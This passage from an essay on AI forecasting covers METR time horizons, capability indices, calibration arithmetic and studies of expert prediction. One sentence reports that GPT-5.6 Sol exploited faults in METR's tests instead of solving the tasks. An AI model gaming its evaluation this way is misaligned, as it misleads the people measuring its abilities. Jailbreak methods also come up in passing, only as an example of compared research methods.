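Later work suggests that the scoring rule explains only some of the jumps. Du and colleagues found that some abilities appear once the training loss falls below a threshold, and that this threshold remains when performance is scored continuously (discussed in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025). *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures and took them as evidence of a real reorganisation inside the model. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes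 that the scoring rule accounts for some reported cases but not all, and that it is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms.

If a jump comes from the scoring rule, researchers can use a continuous score to see the ability improving before the jump. In the example above, the rise from 60% to 80% on single words is obvious long before most whole answers are right. If an ability appears when the loss passes a tipping point, researchers can use the loss as a cue, since they can predict it. But they also need to know where the tipping point is, and they usually find out by training a model that passes it. For an ability that no model has yet shown, such as running a company, they have no earlier case to learn from.

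### Trends over several years

Forecasts of AI progress need a broader measure than one benchmark. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon for this purpose. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks in terms of human time, and the model may finish them much faster.

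The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores about 150.

Both measures have risen steadily. In January 2026 METR (2026) introduced a new version of its task set, Time Horizon 1.1, and found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The new set has 228 tasks instead of 170, and the change moved some of the estimates considerably:

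| Model | 50% horizon, old tasks | 50% horizon, new tasks | 95% interval, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

The estimates for old models fell and those for new models rose, so the measured growth became faster. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

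The tasks have since become too easy to measure the strongest models reliably. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, which left it unclear whether the apparent acceleration was real. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. In June, METR (2026) found that the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model exploited faults in the test instead of solving the task.

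*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a further METR update published in November 2026, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgment. For example, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

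Measurement error in the horizons has a fairly small effect on long-range forecasts. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for more uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so if the doubling time is 89 days, such an error would move the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by about three and a half months.

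Uncertainty about the doubling time matters far more. If the horizon doubles every 207 days, a little slower than METR's figure for the period since 2019, it would double 5.3 times in three years and grow about 39-fold. If it doubles every 89 days, it would double 12.3 times and grow about 5,000-fold. Starting from the 320 minutes of Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon would reach tasks that take a person about five working weeks at the slower rate, or more than 13 working years at the faster one. Both forecasts assume perfectly regular exponential growth, and both rates are close to ones that METR has measured.

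Experts who follow the trend have also misjudged it. Early in 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, predicted the longest horizon any model would have at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, which already allowed for some acceleration, and her 20th percentile was about 15 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra called her next essay on the subject *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

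A trend on METR's tasks may also not hold for ordinary work. METR says its tasks are self-contained, scorable by a program, and much "cleaner" than most real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares an extrapolation of METR's trend with data on AI agents inside two companies. He estimates that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, which are 33 and 41 times shorter than the extrapolation implies. He also argues that the gap is growing, at least at OpenAI.

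The comparison is imperfect, because Naam had to adjust OpenAI's figures for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and METR's contractors know less about a project than a company's own staff and so take longer. It still shows that a forecast depends heavily on which outcome the forecaster chooses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A researcher who uses agents mainly to monitor training runs would overestimate what the agents can do. On tasks that take a person two to four hours, the completion rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

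### When new methods change the trend

A cue can also lose its value when the field changes. Until 2024, developers improved language models largely by training bigger ones on more text. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for correct answers. Performance then depended more on reinforcement learning and on how much computation a model used while answering.

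Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress sped up by fitting eight kinds of curve to only the earlier data for each of four measures, then checking how well each curve predicted later results. For the ECI, METR's horizon (on a logarithmic scale) and an index of mathematics benchmarks, two separate straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the others. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch cautions that several changes in training happened at about the same time, so it can't attribute the acceleration to any one of them.

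The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The three measures on which progress sped up depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. WeirdML also had few early results, so Epoch might have missed an acceleration. But if the difference is real, a researcher's old sense of the pace of progress could have become wrong for mathematics while remaining about right for tasks that the new methods did not target.

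Other parts of a researcher's experience may well still apply. The new methods do not invalidate the scaling laws for loss, and the expectation that next year's models will be better than this year's has also held up. The main change is that models are improving faster. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Over three years, the slower rate adds 18 points, slightly less than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and the faster rate adds 42 points, about twice that difference.

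Even with hindsight, it isn't clear when the change began. Another Epoch AI analysis dates the acceleration to April 2024 for the ECI, before the first reasoning models came out, and to October for METR's series. It is also unclear how long the new pace will last. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that growth has risen from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold a year, and predicts that it will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of compute spending and developers can no longer scale it up so quickly.

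Another change may already have happened, because AI systems now help develop their successors. METR spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the company's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

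Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out. Naam says Anthropic was also partly catching up with its competitors, and cites two economists who think that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is only slightly faster than Epoch's 14. Anthropic's results may mark the start of a faster trend across the industry, or they may be mostly specific to Anthropic.

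### Why a smooth chart is not enough

A defender of researchers' intuition could object that these trends are smooth enough to make AI progress a high-validity environment. The time horizon has grown roughly exponentially since 2019 despite many changes in models and methods.

Part of the smoothness may come from the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth after GPT-4, which had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, may reflect this easier range. Gregory Lewis argues more generally, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, that nobody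 has a measure of AI ability whose units all represent equal improvements, as degrees do for temperature. A straight line on one measure could therefore be a curve on another that is just as reasonable.

The trends can still be useful despite these criticisms. A forecaster can predict METR's horizon without knowing whether its units are equal, and premise 2 is too strong if it denies that today's trends contain any information about the next few years. But the tests of such predictions cover much shorter periods. Epoch's comparison of curves, for instance, relied mainly on prediction errors over six months and looked no further than twelve, so a curve that did well in it could still fail over five years.

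The larger problem with the objection is that a trend can be regular on a chart without researchers learning it from their daily work. To find the trend in time horizons, METR had to time people on a large set of tasks, run models from several companies on the same tasks, and compare the results across years. A researcher who adjusts learning rates and watches loss curves sees none of this. Researchers can look at METR's chart, but so can anyone else, and extending its line to a later date is a simple trend model that gives the same answer whoever uses it.

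Experience would give researchers an advantage if it helped them see when a trend's slope was about to change. Someone who worked on reinforcement learning in early 2024 might have noticed that it was starting to produce results. But to predict a change in the pace of the whole field, they would also need to have learned which promising results lead to one. The ECI and time-horizon trends contain one fairly clear change in slope to learn from, in 2024, and perhaps a second since October 2025.

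## How much usable feedback researchers receive

The third premise of the argument against researchers' intuition is that nobody has had enough feedback on predictions about AI several years ahead. A rough way to test this is to estimate, for each kind of prediction, how long a researcher waits for a result and how many results they see in a career. The results also have to be clear.

### Results in a career

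Changing a hyperparameter, such as the learning rate, gives the fastest feedback. Most training happens on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once, and organisations that share large clusters of them log every job. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters*, analysed logs from SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, and found that GPU jobs lasted just under two hours on average, including short debugging jobs. *Themis* (2019) reports that the median task at a large internet company needed the equivalent of 3.75 hours on one GPU. According to *SAKURAONE* (2026), most jobs in a Japanese project to develop medical language models took tens of minutes, but 13.6% of the jobs that used 17 to 32 machines ran for more than a week.

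Researchers may also have to wait for a free GPU. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) found in *Plenty of Room in the Middle* that the median wait on one university cluster was nearly two hours for jobs that needed one GPU and two days for jobs that needed several. Chemists and chemical engineers ran about two thirds of that cluster's jobs, and queues at AI companies may be shorter. Even with these waits, the result of a small experiment usually arrives within a few days.

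The number of such results one person sees is harder to estimate, because the totals for large clusters combine many users' jobs. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, counted 4 million jobs in 11 months on two clusters at Meta. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports 1.09 million in six months at a datacenter used only for language model development. On the university cluster, 150 people submitted 7,399 jobs in ten days, or about five per person per day.

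Researchers rarely learn five separate things from five jobs. About 90% of the projects in *Themis* explored hyperparameters, with a median of 75 jobs each. *Horizontally Fused Training Array* (2021) describes batches of jobs that one user submitted within a minute, with names that differed only in details such as the learning rate. Researchers mostly get the answer to one question from such a batch, and a mistake in the code or data would affect every run in it. A reasonable guess is that an active researcher gets five separate answers a week, or about 7,000 in 30 years.

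A new method takes longer to test, because the researcher has to implement it, tune it and compare it fairly with older methods. *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether AI systems can replicate published research, gave eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning four weeks to replicate a paper part-time. They started with a written description of a method that already worked. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave experts at most 120 hours to make progress on a research problem, but chose problems for their quick feedback. If inventing and testing a method takes four months on average, a researcher can do it 90 times in a 30-year career.

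Researchers also predict how good the next generation of models will be, and training those models can take months. Epoch AI finds that the time leading developers spend training a language model has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. For 2010, it lists one notable vision model that took a day to train and a language model that took 21 days. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer who started later could use better chips and algorithms. It also notes that developers often announce a model weeks or months after training ends. A year therefore seems a fair estimate of the time from prediction to public result. Researchers can check smaller predictions sooner, because developers release smaller updates more often.

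| Prediction | Wait for the result | Results in a 30-year career |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a hyperparameter change | Hours to days | About 7,000 |
| Whether a new method works | About four months | About 90 |
| How good the next model generation will be | About a year | About 30 |
| What AI will be able to do in five years | Five years | 6 |

The first wait comes from cluster logs, and the last is fixed by definition. The two middle waits and the first three counts are estimates. The count in the last row is for a researcher who makes each forecast when the previous one comes due.

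### How many results it takes to notice overconfidence

Suppose a researcher often says she is 80% sure, but these predictions come true only 60% of the time. She can't tell from two or three failures, because a calibrated forecaster also has bad luck. A standard test would allow a 5% chance of a false alarm if 80% is right, and require an 80% chance of detecting the problem if the true rate is 60%. If the predictions are independent, the number she needs is

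n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.8 − 0.6)]² ≈ 28.6

or 29 after rounding up. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The square roots measure how much luck affects a single result under each assumption, and the denominator is the size of her error. In practice, she should conclude that 80% was too high if 19 or fewer of the 29 predictions come true.

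A researcher needs many more results to notice smaller errors in her confidence. If her 80% predictions come true 70% of the time, she needs 109 results to detect the error. Larrick and Feiler report that people who are 90% confident are typically right just 70% of the time, an error that would take about 20 results to detect.

At the rates in the table, a researcher needs six weeks to collect 29 results for hyperparameters, almost ten years for new methods and 29 years for model generations. Making 29 five-year forecasts one after another would take 145 years. A test that keeps false alarms below 5% would detect her overconfidence only 18% of the time from the six forecasts that fit into a career. These figures assume that she writes down every prediction and gives each one a probability of 80%.

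Some results are more informative than this calculation assumes. A researcher who predicts a loss of 2.1 and gets 2.6 learns the size and direction of her error from a single run. She can also check after one year whether a five-year forecast is on course, though she learns only about the first year.

Learning which cues predict an outcome is much harder than noticing overconfidence. Larrick and Feiler say that high-level expertise takes thousands of hours of experience, and that people stop improving when their practice no longer challenges them. Someone who tunes similar models for years may therefore learn less than one would expect from 7,000 results.

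### Asking many questions at once

A forecaster could make up for some of the delay by asking 50 questions about the same five years, but less than the number suggests, because the answers aren't independent. Faster progress in general raises scores on most benchmarks. Someone who in early 2024 expected the old pace to continue would have forecast too little progress on mathematics, programming and time horizons, for much the same reason.

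If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, then n questions tell her as much about her average accuracy as this number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, chosen only for illustration, 50 questions are worth about three independent ones. Adding questions hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3. She would need nine rounds of five-year forecasts, or 45 years, to reach 29. With a correlation of 0.1, the limit is ten per round, and she would need three rounds, or 15 years. Choosing questions that depend on different things is therefore better than adding more about the same trend. Making a new five-year forecast every year has a similar drawback, because each forecast shares four of its five years with the one before.

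Researchers can also learn from other people's forecasts. The years from the Dartmouth workshop in 1956 to 2026 contain 14 consecutive five-year periods. Three independent results from each would give 42, enough for the test above. But early forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and Armstrong and Sotala's database contained only 15 predictions whose dates had passed. Premise 3 is therefore right about any one researcher's experience. It is nearly right about the field as a whole, partly because so few people kept proper records, though better records could slowly change that.

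### Unclear and misleading results

Even a forecast whose date has passed provides little feedback if people can't agree on whether it was right. Suppose someone predicts AGI by 2030, and by then AI systems do most written work better than people but can't manage a project for a month without help. The forecaster can call this AGI and a critic can deny it, each using a reasonable definition. A forecaster who chooses a definition only after seeing the outcome will rarely discover a mistake.

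Benchmarks avoid this dispute because they give a number, but the number can still be misleading. If the test questions get into a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model may score well by remembering the answers. A researcher who predicted a high score then seems to have been right about the model's ability. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks secret to prevent contamination.

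A benchmark may also become too easy, and its organisers may retire or replace it before a long-range forecast comes due. For example, a forecast of 150 minutes for GPT-5's time horizon would have been too high on METR's old tasks and too low on its new ones.

Researchers also see a biased sample of results. They know about their own failures, but other people's failures often go unpublished, and companies have little reason to tell competitors what didn't work. Anyone who relies on published papers will probably overestimate how often new ideas succeed.

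A researcher's own experiments can be a biased sample too. Hu and colleagues describe users who start several configurations and decide from early results which ones to stop. *SAKURAONE* reports that jobs cancelled by users took up 73.5% of the GPU time in the Japanese project. Many of those runs had probably already converged, and stopping runs early saves money. But a researcher who stops a run because it looks hopeless never finds out whether it would have recovered. Her belief that a bad start leads to a bad finish may well be correct, and she could test it by letting a few such runs continue.

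Forecasts can also influence their own outcomes, as the physician's hunches about typhoid did. For example, a research director might predict that her company's next model will score 90% on a programming benchmark by December. Managers might then make that score a target and move staff, compute and data towards programming. If the model reaches 90%, the director may conclude that she understands where AI is heading, even though her forecast helped produce the result.

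The achievement is real, unlike the physician's skill, and the director has learned what her company can do when it tries, which is useful for planning. But she has learned little about how well she can predict progress that she can't influence. Forecasts about other companies' models would test that better.

### METR's trial of AI coding tools

People can misjudge even work they have just finished. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of AI coding tools that METR ran that year. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks, each about two hours long, from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They first predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When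 they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

METR also gave outside experts a detailed description of the study, asked them to predict the result, and paid more for more accurate predictions.

| Forecast or result | Effect of AI on the time a task took |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
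| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

The confidence interval for the measured increase in time ran from 2% to 39%. The developers had used the tools for many hours and still believed AI had saved them time.

The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they weren't poor judges of their work in general. Developers get feedback on such forecasts whenever they finish a task. But in the trial they did each task only once, with or without AI, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Some said that using AI took less effort. They may have judged effort when asked about time, which would be attribute substitution, but the trial didn't test this.

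A machine learning researcher who compares a modified training run with an unchanged one has the comparison that these developers lacked. She has no such comparison for the belief that reinforcement learning sped up the whole field, or that AI tools have doubled her output, so even after years of experience she could be as mistaken on those questions as the developers were.

The machine learning experts included people from leading AI companies, but their average forecast was almost identical to the economists', so technical knowledge gave no visible advantage on this question. All 54 experts were predicting the same number, and a single outcome is little evidence of how well they forecast in general.

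The trial has other limits. The participants were software developers, and nobody asked them to predict a training run or the future of AI. Becker and colleagues found evidence that AI slowed the developers down partly because their projects were large and mature and they knew them extremely well. The AI tools also date from early 2025. According to METR (2025), the lesson that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up is much more robust than the lesson that AI slows developers down.

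METR started a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for these ten (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new recruits (15% less to 9% more).

But METR doesn't trust these figures. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but considers the data very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, found speedups from 5% to 25% depending on the tasks and developers.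 The developers tended to hold back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so their beliefs partly determined which results METR could collect, much as a researcher's beliefs determine which training runs continue.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent claimed to be three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. Seven people reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

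METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier trial and had brought their estimates closer to the truth, although they may have overcorrected or may do different work. If the first explanation is right, learning of one measured result improved their judgment when daily use of the tools had not.

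## How well researchers judge experiments

The fourth premise of the argument against researchers' intuition is that skill with training runs does not carry over to predictions about AI several years ahead. This matters only if researchers have that skill. They run experiments constantly and see most results within days, which should help them develop it. But the developers in METR's trial also had years of practice, and they still misjudged how AI affected their own work. A few studies have tested machine learning researchers on local judgments. Experience helped in some, while in others experts did no better than chance.

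### Tuning a model while watching the results

Many people in machine learning believe that choosing hyperparameters is an art that takes experience. Anand, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Black Magic in Deep Learning*, tested this by giving 31 people up to two hours each to tune a small model that sorts photographs into ten classes. Everyone had the same model, data, GPU and random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Participants could change 15 hyperparameters but did not know which dataset or model they were working with, so they could not reuse settings they remembered. They chose some settings, watched the loss as the model trained, stopped the run if it looked bad, and tried again. Each participant then submitted one final set of choices, and the researchers trained the model with it ten times and tested it on new images.

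The choices greatly affected accuracy, which varied widely around an average of 42% when the researchers tried 320 random combinations. Among the participants, the rank correlation between months of experience and final accuracy was 0.60. With only 31 people, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.8, so the relationship is probably real but could be modest or strong. More experienced participants also needed fewer attempts to reach an accuracy of 25% or 50%.

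It is less clear what the experienced participants knew. Most of them left the optional settings at their default values at first, while the novices changed them immediately, and everyone who began with the defaults finished above 50%. Starting with the defaults is a rule that can be written down and followed without trained intuition. Some of the advantage may still have come from recognising patterns in the loss. Participants could pick a reason for each choice from a short list, and the experienced ones picked "just a guess" much less often. But these answers are unreliable. The novices, who had no experience, attributed 22% of their choices to past experience, probably because they confused it with their earlier attempts in the same session.

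The study also counted anyone with more than nine months of experience as an "expert", so the correlation is mostly evidence that some practice is better than none, not that 20 years are better than two. Participants had also chosen how much experience to get, and people with a talent for this work may be the ones who stay in it. Still, experience was associated with better results in this setting, which best meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions because it offers regular cues and feedback within minutes.

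Participants in the study had to find good settings, not predict how a run would turn out, and they could recover from a bad guess by trying something else.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

Researchers more often have to judge an idea before anyone has run it. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of judgment in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, for example two ways of tricking a language model into breaking its safety rules. Each pair came from a single paper, whose team had compared the two methods on at least three benchmarks. The method that won on more benchmarks counted as the better one. A language model summarized each method, leaving out the results.

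Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle human language. The researchers had published 18.6 papers on average, and 68% had published on the topic they were judging. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on each pair. Wen and colleagues also further trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding relevant papers.

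| Who predicted | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% | 35% to 63% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% | 45% to 73% |
| Trained model | 29 | 64.4% | 50% to 77% |

The intervals are wide because there are few pairs. The majority vote's true accuracy could be 60%, but it is very unlikely to be as high as 75%. The model's 16-point lead over the majority is also uncertain. If the two sets of answers were independent, the interval for that lead would run from about −5 to 36 points.

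The second row overstates the experts' skill because Wen and colleagues used the same 45 pairs, an average of nine per topic, both to pick the best expert on each topic and to score them. If five people answered nine questions by tossing coins, the best of them would get about 69% right on average, so a best score of 60% isn't evidence of skill.

The experts agreed with the majority on their pair 75.1% of the time, which sounds like a strong consensus. But each expert's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people tossing coins would each agree with their majority 68.75% of the time:

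(2 × 5 + 10 × 4 + 20 × 3) / (32 × 5) = 110/160 = 0.6875

The numerator is the sum of the majority sizes over the 32 possible outcomes of five tosses. The experts therefore agreed only somewhat more than people guessing would, though with 45 pairs the difference is too large to be luck alone. They seem to have shared some beliefs about what makes a method work, but those beliefs did not help them on these pairs.

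The experts may have shared a belief that sophisticated mathematics is a good sign. Wen and colleagues looked separately at pairs in which the more mathematically complex method lost, and found that the complexity often misled the experts. This would be attribute substitution, with the experts judging how well a method works by how impressive it sounds. However, anyone with even a slight preference for complex methods will do badly on pairs chosen because the complex method lost, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how often the belief causes errors in practice.

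Researchers may judge ideas better than this test suggests. The 45 pairs came from a subset that Wen and colleagues describe as challenging, and the model also did worse on it than on the full set of 1,585, where it was right 77% of the time. The experts saw short summaries, without code or early results. A researcher choosing a method to work on for months would normally take more than nine minutes, and would probably ask a colleague or run a small pilot experiment. She would also choose among ideas that vary more in quality. Both methods in most of these pairs had been good enough for a published comparison, and many ideas that researchers reject never get that far.

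The published winner also may not be the better idea. Anand and colleagues found that even experts using the same model could get results 5 percentage points apart in accuracy because of their hyperparameters, and they urged researchers to tune rival methods as carefully as their own. If a team has not done so, an expert who correctly judges which idea is better could still mispredict which method scored higher.

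### How predictable single experiments are

The experts' poor result could mean that the descriptions contained no useful cues, or that the experts had not learned them. The model's score on the full set suggests that there were cues. GPT-4.1 got 51.9% right before extra training, about the same as guessing, and 77% after training on 6,000 earlier pairs with known winners. A researcher who tests a new method every four months would see about 90 results in a career, so 6,000 pairs is about 67 careers' worth. Researchers also learn from papers, but they rarely guess the result before reading it, so papers rarely show them that a prediction was wrong.

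The model may have learned patterns in published papers, such as how people describe a method they are proposing, rather than what makes ideas work. Wen and colleagues checked hundreds of these possible shortcuts and found that the model relied noticeably on only a minority of them, though they could not rule out others. They also tested it on 33 pairs from unpublished projects, where it was right 63.6% of the time. With so few pairs, the confidence interval runs from 47% to 78%, so this result alone doesn't exclude guessing.

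Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, used new experiments rather than published papers. They took eight small tasks from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, and had AI models propose changes to a working solution. To get failures as well as successes, they asked for half of the changes to be plausible ideas that would make the score worse. One successful change added a second model and averaged its predictions with those of the first, which cut the error score from 0.432 to 0.361. The researchers ran every change and asked five language models to predict the new score from the existing code, its score, and the proposed change.

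The best predictor was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Over 269 ideas, its predictions shared about half their variance with the real changes (an R² of 0.49), and it got the direction right for 82% of the ideas. These experiments therefore had cues that a predictor could use without any record of that particular project. Predictability varied a lot between tasks. Opus 5.5 reached an R² of 0.94 on detecting abusive comments but only 0.39 on identifying dog breeds. One of its worst misses was a proposal for the dog-breed task to constrain the initial model ten times more strongly. The AI model that proposed the change expected it to hurt, and Opus 5.5 predicted a large drop, but the score rose substantially.

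Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate the size of the changes, because the predicted changes were smaller than the real ones. For Opus 5.5, a line fitted to the predictions rises by 0.61 for each unit of real change. But a forecaster with imperfect information should make predictions that vary less than the outcomes, for the same reason that the best guess at Julie's grades is closer to the average than her early reading was. It is more useful to ask how large the real change was, on average, for each unit that the model predicted. This slope is R² divided by the first one:

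0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.80

When Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of one unit, the real gain was about 0.8 on average, so scaling its predictions down slightly would have made them more accurate.

Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so nobody knows how much of the other half of the variance was noise. Training involves random choices, so the same experiment can produce different scores. For their benchmark, TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn estimated this noise on a different set of experiments by repeating 24 of them nine times each with new random seeds. They measured prediction error in units of the typical change from one experiment to the next within a project. Even someone who knew the true average result of every experiment would miss by about 0.21 units. Predicting that the score would stay the same as last time gave an error of 0.61, and AI models had closed about half of the gap between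 these two errors.

The floor of 0.21 is probably too low, because it covers the noise from training and scoring but not the differences between programmers' implementations of the same description. Either way, single experiments in machine learning fall between chess and the stock market in predictability, because they have cues that a predictor can learn and a fair amount of luck that no predictor can remove.

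Neither study asked people to predict the scores, so we don't know whether experienced researchers could also predict half of the variance. The models learned largely from what researchers wrote, but this doesn't mean researchers could match them, because on the 45 pairs the trained model picked up information that was missing from the experts' votes. Researchers may do better than the models on their own projects, where they know the code and have seen dozens of earlier runs, but they may also do worse. A company that logs its experiments could find out with little effort by asking researchers to predict the score before each run.

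### Ratings before and after the work

Another way to test researchers' judgment is to have them rate ideas, then have the ideas carried out and see whether the ratings hold up. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models, 19 written by NLP researchers and 24 by an AI system. Expert reviewers had rated the ideas in an earlier study without knowing where they came from. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 other researchers, who each spent an average of 103 hours carrying out one idea and wrote a short paper about the results. A further 58 experts reviewed the finished projects, again without knowing the source of the ideas.

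| Average rating for effectiveness, out of 10 | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| 19 ideas from researchers | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| 24 ideas from the AI system | 6.00 | 4.13 |

Before anyone carried out the projects, the experts thought the AI system's ideas would be clearly more effective. Afterwards, the AI ideas had the lower average rating, although the difference could be due to chance. A manager who funded projects based on the first ratings would have favored the AI system's ideas without getting better results.

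The reviewers rated the researchers' ideas at roughly the right level overall, since the average for effectiveness hardly moved. But they showed little discrimination, meaning they were poor at telling which ideas would turn out better than others. Si and colleagues report that the correlation between ratings before and after was weak in most cases. For the AI system's ideas, the correlation between excitement ratings was moderately negative.

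The reviewers' comments help to explain this. One reviewer described an idea's results as "pretty hard to predict" and said that it would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Many reviewers rated an idea on the assumption that it would work, rather than judging whether it would. They also rewarded plans that were impractical to carry out. One AI-generated idea called for native speakers of many languages to judge a model's answers, which reviewers found exciting. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead, and a later reviewer counted that as a weakness. Researchers replaced a planned human evaluation in this way for six AI-generated ideas, but the drop in ratings remained when Si and colleagues left those six out.

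The reviewers' judgment is only part of the reason the correlations are weak. With 19 ideas in one group and 24 in the other, any correlation is uncertain, and noisy ratings would shrink it. Different people gave the two sets of ratings, and the second set measures what experts thought of a project, which depends on how well someone else carried it out. The ideas were also similar, since all were prompting methods that someone could test within three months, and experts may find it much harder to rank 43 reasonable-looking ideas than to tell a good idea from a hopeless one.

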